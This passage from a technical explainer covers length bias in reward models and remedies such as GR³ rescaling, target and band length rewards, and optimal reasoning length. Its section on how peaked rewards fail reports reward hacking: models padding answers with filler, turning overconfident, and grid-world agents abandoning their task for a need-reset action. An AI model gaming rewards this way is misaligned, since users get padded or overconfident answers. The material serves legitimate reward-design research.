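Correcting for length can also go too far. *One Bias After Another* (2026) scores concise and verbose correct answers to math questions alongside incorrect ones, and reports that state-of-the-art reward models can penalize verbosity. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), reweighting the training comparisons by length alone raised accuracy on hard cases, but lowered accuracy on easy cases and unfamiliar data far more than the paper's main method did. The length reweighting was a rough check, not a carefully tuned correction.

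A developer who wants to keep a best length could replace the fitted curve instead of only removing it. If $\hat b(x)$ is the average reward at length $x$ and $u(x)$ is people's utility for that length, the new reward is

$$r(c,y)-\hat b(x)+u(x)$$

None of these studies tests this combination. The estimate of $u$ should come from comparisons in which longer versions contain more useful material, because subtracting $\hat b$ also removes the average value of the information in longer answers. Both curves should be in log-odds, since the size of the reward affects training.

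### Rescaling rewards within a group

Group relative rescaling (GR³), which Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) propose in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its scores. It builds on GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. GR³ multiplies the quality reward $R$ of a response of length $\ell$ by a factor that falls with length:

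$$\hat R = \frac{R}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

Here $\bar\ell$ is the group's average length, and Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.33. A response of average length with a quality reward of 0.9 gets a final reward of 0.68. A response half as long gets the same final reward with a quality reward of 0.79.

Multiplying prevents a language model from earning reward just by being brief, since a response with $R=0$ gets no reward at any length. When Li and colleagues subtracted a length penalty instead, responses quickly became shorter and task performance fell at every penalty strength they tried.

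With ordinary GRPO, Qwen3-8B's score on a chat benchmark rose from 77.2 to 90.6, but its responses doubled in length, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With GR³, the score rose to 92.8 and responses stayed about the same length, at 1,178 tokens. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained with GR³ solved 60.1% of problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, using 7,923 tokens on average, compared with 57.1% and 11,079 tokens when trained with GRPO. On one coding benchmark, GR³ scored 41.6, slightly below GRPO's 42.4.

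GR³ has no best length of its own, because the shorter of two equally good responses always gets more reward. At the group's average length, cutting 1% of the text raises the length factor by about 0.25%, so a cut increases the overall reward unless it lowers the quality reward by at least that much. If the quality reward peaks at the raters' ideal length, small cuts from there lower it by almost nothing, so the trained model's responses will end up somewhat shorter than the ideal.

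A later test found a larger loss of quality. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, measured how often GR³ moves a response from above its group's average to below it, or the reverse. Training makes above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely, so crossing the average reverses the effect of training on that response. With continuous rewards, 11.7% of responses crossed the average, but only 0.3% did when the researchers converted the same rewards to pass or fail.

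Their alternative uses quality alone to decide which responses are above average, then gives a bonus to those shorter than that group's average length. It still favors brevity among good responses, but short responses of below-average quality get no bonus. With responses about 30% shorter than those from training on quality alone, it kept 98% to 102% of the gain in quality, while GR³ kept 70% to 76%.

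| Remedy | Assumption about length | Effect on a best length of 400 words |
|---|---|---|
| Linear penalty | The bias is a straight line of known slope | Keeps it if the slope is right, moves it if not |
| ODIN | Quality has no linear relation to length | Tends to move it to the data's average length |
| Local regression | Quality is the same at every length, on average | Removes it |
| FiMi-RM | Any relation between reward and length is bias | Removes most or all of it |
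| GR³ | Shorter is better at equal quality | Moves it to a shorter length |

### Rewards with a target or a band

Some rewards specify the length directly. For example, L1-Exact, listed by Li and colleagues, subtracts a multiple of $|\ell-\ell_T|$, the distance from a target length. In the drift example, a reward of $-0.5\,|x-4|$ would move the mean from 300 words to 393, slightly closer to the target than the quadratic reward does, because the absolute-distance reward doesn't flatten out near its peak.

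Many length rewards only set an upper limit. DAPO, for example, applies no penalty up to a certain length. Beyond that, the penalty grows until it reaches its maximum at the length limit. DAPO does not penalize responses for being too short.

Language models trained with a length limit can end up writing responses far shorter than the limit. *DLER* (2025) describes a model whose responses settled at about 2,000 tokens under a limit of 4,000. On many prompts, all 16 sampled responses received zero reward, mostly because they were too long, so training had no better response to reinforce. Easy prompts with short answers then dominated training. Discarding prompts on which every response got the same reward helped the model use more of the allowed length.

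A single limit also suits some prompts better than others. Li and colleagues found that training with a 4,000-token limit reduced accuracy on the difficult AIME problems from 41.0% with ordinary GRPO to 32.5%. On the easier MATH-500 benchmark, accuracy fell only from 87.2% to 86.5%.

A band allows for some uncertainty about the best length. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) trains a model to imitate users and takes the length of the user's real reply as the target. There is no penalty if the ratio $\rho$ of generated to real length lies between $\rho_{\min}$ and $\rho_{\max}$. Outside that range, the penalty is

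$$\min\left\{\lambda_{\text{short}}\frac{\max(\rho_{\min}-\rho,\,0)}{\rho_{\min}}+\lambda_{\text{long}}\frac{\max(\rho-\rho_{\max},\,0)}{\rho_{\max}},\ p_{\text{cap}}\right\}$$

In one of the two domains, the penalty weight is 0.45 for replies that are too short and 0.15 for those that are too long, with the penalty capped at 0.25. The reward is therefore flat within the accepted range and falls more steeply below it than above it. It is also flat at both extremes, where the penalty has reached its cap. A reply 2.7 times the upper limit already gets the maximum penalty, so a model that starts with longer replies than that gains no reward by shortening them slightly.

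For one user's preferred length, the band could cover the uncertainty in the estimate. After 33 choices, the user in the earlier example had a 95% interval of 210 to 420 words. A reward that is flat across that range doesn't push responses towards its center, which is only a guess at the length the user prefers.

### When accuracy peaks at an intermediate length

For reasoning models, researchers can look for a best length by measuring accuracy, without collecting anyone's preferences. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, presented at ICML 2026, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained three small models with several length penalties at different strengths. This produced families of models with similar training but different average output lengths.

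In many tests on four mathematics and two coding benchmarks, accuracy rose with average response length up to a point, then leveled off or fell. The best length-penalized version of Qwen3-4B-Base solved 24.7% of AIME 2024 problems with about 6,600 tokens per response, while the unpenalized version solved 19.5% with more than 12,000. The pattern was weaker for Qwen3-1.7B, whose unpenalized version matched or slightly outperformed the best penalized one.

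Nohara and colleagues also sampled many responses to each problem and checked whether the most common answer was correct. The accuracy of the most common answer kept rising with length, even where the accuracy of single responses had leveled off or fallen. A made-up example with two problems shows how this can happen.

| Model | Correct responses, problem 1 | Correct responses, problem 2 | Average accuracy | Most common answer correct |
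|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter reasoning | 90% | 10% | 50% | Problem 1 only |
| Longer reasoning | 45% | 45% | 45% | Both problems |

With longer reasoning, the wrong responses are spread over many answers, so 45% is enough to make the correct answer the most common one. Nohara and colleagues measured this spread as the share of responses that differ from the most common answer. Among the longest outputs, this share rose with length. In three of the four cases they show in detail, it was also high for the shortest outputs, where the models had not settled on one answer.

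The best length therefore depends on how people will use the model. A developer who shows users a single response should aim for a length near the peak in single-response accuracy, while one who takes a majority vote over many responses may gain from longer reasoning.

The experiment compares differently trained models, so it doesn't show that lengthening one model's reasoning would have the same effect. The best penalty strength also varied between methods and models, so a target length from one experiment could be wrong for another model.

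### How peaked rewards fail

A peaked reward encourages padding when a response is shorter than the target, just as a linear one does. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes language models that learn to add repeated statements and empty phrases when longer responses score higher. Suppose a question needs only 100 words and the reward peaks at 400, with $w=0.25$. Adding 300 words of filler raises the reward by 2.25, as much as an improvement in content that raters would prefer 90% of the time. A developer can reduce this risk by setting the target for each prompt, or by penalizing only excess length and relying on the content score to penalize answers that are too short.

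The target may also be wrong. If raters in the drift example want 200 words, training towards 400 lowers their average utility from −0.50 to −0.88. The linear reward would lower it to −9.25, so the peaked reward does less harm even with the wrong target. But weakening the penalty for drift, or training for longer, only brings the model closer to 400 words.

A reward for length can also change other attributes. Under the formula for the trained model, a reward that depends only on length changes how often each length occurs but not what responses of a given length are like. If the starting model's 200-word answers contain fewer caveats than its 400-word answers, training it to write 200 words instead of 400 will reduce the number of caveats.

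Lamparth and colleagues found a side effect of this kind when they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a linear length penalty. Responses became shorter, but they expressed more confidence and were less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. The same training without the penalty didn't change confidence or accuracy.

Lamparth and colleagues explain this as the language model exploiting other flaws in the reward model once extra length stops raising the reward. A simpler explanation is that caveats take up words. Either way, a peaked reward could have the same effect on responses above its target. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published methods for reducing reward bias and found that none came with enough evidence to rule out such shifts. They recommend measuring the confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to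 hear) of the trained model's responses, as well as their length.

The last failure comes from research on rewards modeled on bodily needs. In Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin's *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent has internal states, such as hydration, each with a set point. Its drive is the distance from those set points, and its reward is the reduction in drive:

$$r_t=d(H_t)-d(H_{t+1})$$

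A hungry agent gets a positive reward for food, but an agent that is already full gets a negative reward for the same food. This is an ideal-point model in which the reward is the change in utility. Without discounting, the rewards sum to the starting drive (how far the agent is from its ideal point) minus the final drive, so their total can never exceed the starting drive.

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, found that this limit does not make the reward safe. Agents in a small grid world had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They also had three needs, which they could relieve by exploring, picking things up and opening doors. In some runs, they could also take an action that reset all three needs to zero but did nothing for the task.

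Agents learned the task in 2 of 80 runs with the reset action and in 71 of 80 without it. With the reset action, their needs stayed low, but their behavior remained close to random. In one training setup, rewarding only the task worked in 11 of 20 runs, but adding the needs and the reset action reduced this to 1 of 20.

Completing the task could earn more reward than abandoning it. Satisfying needs could earn at most 0.75, while Metoyer found solutions worth at least 1.46 on all 200 layouts checked. The best of these used the reset once or twice and still reached the goal. So the limit on the reward worked as intended, but the learning algorithm failed to find the better strategy. A penalty of 0.01 per reset raised the number of successful runs to only 3 of 20, while a penalty of 0.1 raised it to all 20.

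These were small agents learning from scratch, whereas a language model can already answer questions before reinforcement learning begins. However, reaching a target length is also easier than giving a good answer, and Li and colleagues saw language models shorten their responses at the expense of the task when the length penalty was a separate term. Multiplying the quality reward by a factor that peaks at the target length would remove the reward for a bad answer of the right length. But this product could still rank a good answer of the wrong length below a worse one of the right length, which is the problem Weng and colleagues found with GR³.
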